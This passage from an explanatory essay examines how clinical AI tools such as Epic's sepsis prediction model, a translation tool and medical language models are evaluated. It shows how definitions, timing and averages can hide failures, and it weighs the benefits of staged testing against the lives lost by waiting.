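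Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the threshold was hypothetical and too low for most doctors and nurses, who would get fewer false alarms with a higher one. A higher threshold would also make the model miss more cases, and changing the threshold cannot raise the AUROC. The threshold of 6 was realistic, since Michigan's hospital operations committee had picked it for real alerts. Epic also argued that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, that its customers have "complete transparency", and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Treating even some of those patients earlier would matter a great deal, but how many would have been treated earlier depends on whether staff still respond promptly to an alarm that is usually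 wrong.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Sepsis has no single definitive test, so anyone evaluating a model has to choose how to determine which patients had it. Epic used billing codes, while Michigan used clinical criteria from two federal agencies. One Michigan researcher accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. Epic's definition also tended to date the onset of sepsis after clinicians had begun to act on it.

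The definition of sepsis alone can considerably change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC of Epic's newer model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

Timing had an even larger effect on the original model. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as an input. Its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan by discarding all scores after a certain point.

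| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all these patients developed sepsis, the alerts in the last row were about as accurate as picking patients at random. The model's reliance on doctors' suspicions was probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the AUROC of Epic's model fell more over the same period, by 0.15.

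The original model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that independent tests put the model's AUROC between 0.47 and 0.83. This range overstates the differences between hospitals, because the lowest figure matches the strictest cutoff in the table above and the highest matches a study that defined sepsis by billing codes.

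Doctors and nurses had little chance of noticing any of this. An alert for a patient who is already on antibiotics looks like a correct prediction. A missed case produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to connect it with the model. Staff see false alarms, but one about a very sick patient can pass for reasonable caution.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

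The number of false alarms still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With its threshold set to catch 60%, Michigan would catch about 25 of 41 cases per 1,000 patients and have about 160 false alarms, while MetroHealth in Cleveland would catch 11 of 18 and have about 40. Even 60% is generous, because the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. It excluded them because the model is unreliable without a blood count, but they made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to 42%.

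The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the AUROC fell by one to three points. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that performance did not drop significantly before treatment. The one exception in their results came under the definition used to train the model, where the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Lactate is a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

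Neither result shows whether the model finds patients whom doctors would miss altogether. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so they could not count patients whom nobody treated for sepsis, although an alarm would have been most valuable for those patients.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

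### A changed pronoun in an asylum claim

A doctor can at least examine the patient, but when an asylum seeker speaks only Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, neither she nor the official reading her statement can check the English version against the original. In 2023 Andrew Deck reported on the news site Rest of World that a US court had rejected a Pashto speaker's asylum claim because her written statement contradicted her interviews. She had told interviewers that she was alone during a particular event, but the statement implied that other people were with her. A translator who reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

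One wrong pronoun would hardly lower a translation tool's average score, and nothing in the English sentence suggested an error. Predicting a model's average score in a language, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did for mathematics, would not have revealed this error either. Someone who knew both languages had to compare the two texts to find it, and that happened only after the rejection.

### How many hospitals test their models

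US hospitals now report more testing, but the figures depend on whether they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records systems, according to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government report. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Only 71% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. After introducing the models, 79% monitored at least some of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) gives a lower monitoring figure of 58%, which matches the government's figure for hospitals that monitored all or most of their models.

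Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study of 2023 data, which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive AI models had used their own data to test the models' accuracy.

These answers are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals invited to the 2024 survey responded. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. A "yes" also doesn't show what the hospital measured. For example, Michigan could have tested the original sepsis model on its own patients and obtained 0.87 or 0.47, depending on which scores it counted. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models, and the rural clinics in the developer's plans would probably have even fewer people able to run such tests.

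### Language models that fail on particular questions

The survey figures cover predictive models, but *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) reports that hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which includes language models, more widely than predictive AI. These models can score very well on a medical test and still repeatedly fail a few kinds of question.

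*Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of parents' questions about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four models, the best of ten families in an initial screening, recommended the right course of action in 477 of 480 answers. Eight answers (1.7%) contained a serious safety failure, all from two groups of related prompts. In a harder round, 13 of 360 answers (3.6%) failed on safety, again in only two scenarios. These rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a given family. Most parents will never get a dangerous answer if the questions that cause trouble are rare, but the real failure rate could be many times higher if one of them is common, such as whether to change a child's ADHD medication.

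How a person talks to the model can also matter. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (2026) tested three models on invented conversations with adults who thought they might have ADHD. When the user grew more certain without offering more evidence, 22.2% of responses went beyond what the evidence supported, compared with 9.6% when the user supplied more clinical information instead. A test with only neutral, well-informed questions would have missed most of this problem.

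Overall scores can also hide poor performance at one stage of a task. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were accurate at naming a final diagnosis but much worse at listing the possible illnesses early on. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that all 21 models failed more than 80% of the questions about such lists. But the study counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list that missed one illness scored the same as an entirely wrong one.

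Giving users sources they can check does not solve the problem. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), which concerns an operation on young boys, every citation from the medical search tool OpenEvidence was verifiable, but the tool made five of the nine severe errors the researchers found across five systems. This is good evidence that harmful advice can come with real citations, though with only nine errors it is weak evidence that OpenEvidence is the most dangerous of the five.

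### When an unknown limit causes harm

A model's failure rate is only one part of the harm it does. A rough formula is

expected harm = *n* × *f* × (1 − *d*) × *s*

where *n* is the number of times people use the model, *f* is the share of uses in which it fails, *d* is the chance that someone catches a failure in time, and *s* is the average harm from a failure that nobody catches.

The original sepsis model missed 67% of cases, so its *f* was very high, but *d* was also high because doctors usually recognised sepsis themselves. The misses would have done most damage where staff had learned to assume that a patient was safe if no alarm sounded. The false alarms were each less serious but far more numerous, and could lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take nurses away from other patients. With the asylum statement, *d* was close to zero and *s* could be deportation to a dangerous country,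 so even a very accurate translation tool could do great harm.

Using one model at many sites increases *n* and makes rare failures harder to recognise. Suppose a fault in the new sepsis model seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and each of its 731 hospitals admits 15,000 patients a year. About 1,100 patients would be harmed nationally each year, but each hospital would see only one or two cases and could easily attribute them to chance. Doctors at different hospitals make different mistakes, so a second hospital may catch what the first one missed, but this is less likely if both rely on the same model. Hospitals could find such a fault much sooner by pooling their reports, and Epic, whose software they share, is well placed to organise this.

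### Testing before, during and after release

The quickest check is local validation, in which a hospital runs the model on past records of patients whose outcomes it already knows. This puts nobody at risk and lets the hospital see which threshold suits its patients. The result can be badly wrong if the hospital includes scores from after treatment began, as with Michigan's figure of 0.87.

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts before deciding whether to use the new sepsis model. At a balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, a median of 3.4 hours before patients met the definition of sepsis. It also flagged 21% of all patients, and only 11% of those developed sepsis. Because staff did not see the alerts, the alerts could not affect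 which patients received antibiotics and were therefore counted as cases. But a silent trial cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

A silent trial is also harder to run once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four health systems were already using the original in patient care and could not turn it off.

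A hospital group can measure the benefit by releasing the model in stages. It switches the model on in a few randomly chosen wards, compares treatment times and deaths with those in the other wards, and extends it only if the results are good. Some patients are still exposed to the model's mistakes, but far fewer than if every ward had started at once. Deaths are rare enough that a small group of hospitals might need years to detect a difference in death rates, so the first evidence would usually come from treatment times.

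Monitoring continues after full release and can catch later changes, such as a new laboratory test or a different mix of patients. But the model now influences the data used to evaluate it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may count as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having doctors review a random sample of patients who triggered no alert. At the miss rate Michigan found for the original model, 100 such records would have contained about five cases of sepsis.

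The clinics' developer could combine these methods. First, the model would draft notes that nobody used, and doctors would compare a sample of them with the nurses' own notes. Then a few clinics would use the drafts, and nurses would record every correction. The developer would need to sort the errors by topic, because an average could hide a cluster like those in the ADHD study.

### Lives lost by waiting

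Patients may die during testing who would have lived if their hospital had used the model sooner. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited by Dutta and colleagues, and US hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults with sepsis each year. Suppose that 10% of these patients die, that an alarm gets one in five patients treated an hour earlier, and that this lowers their risk of death by 4%. Using the alarm in every US hospital would save nearly 1,400 lives a year. A month's delay would result in more than 100 preventable deaths, and three years' delay in about 4,000.

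The calculation assumes that the alarm speeds up treatment, which a trial needs to test. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner after a hospital introduced the original model. Dutta and colleagues describe another study, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on that model. But that study identified patients by billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

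How long a trial takes depends mostly on how many sepsis cases a hospital sees. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, it needs about 370 patients with sepsis. Mass General Brigham saw that many in 11 days. Its two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so one of them alone would need more than three years. For a large health system, such a short delay poses little risk to patients compared with adopting an alarm that does not work. A small hospital would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals, or to start using a model that has worked well at those hospitals and keep checking it.

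The case for starting early is stronger where patients have few alternatives. In a clinic without a doctor, even a mediocre model may be better than no help, but its mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed. The developer could begin with tasks whose output nurses can check, such as drafting notes of visits they attended, and wait for test results before letting the model suggest treatments.
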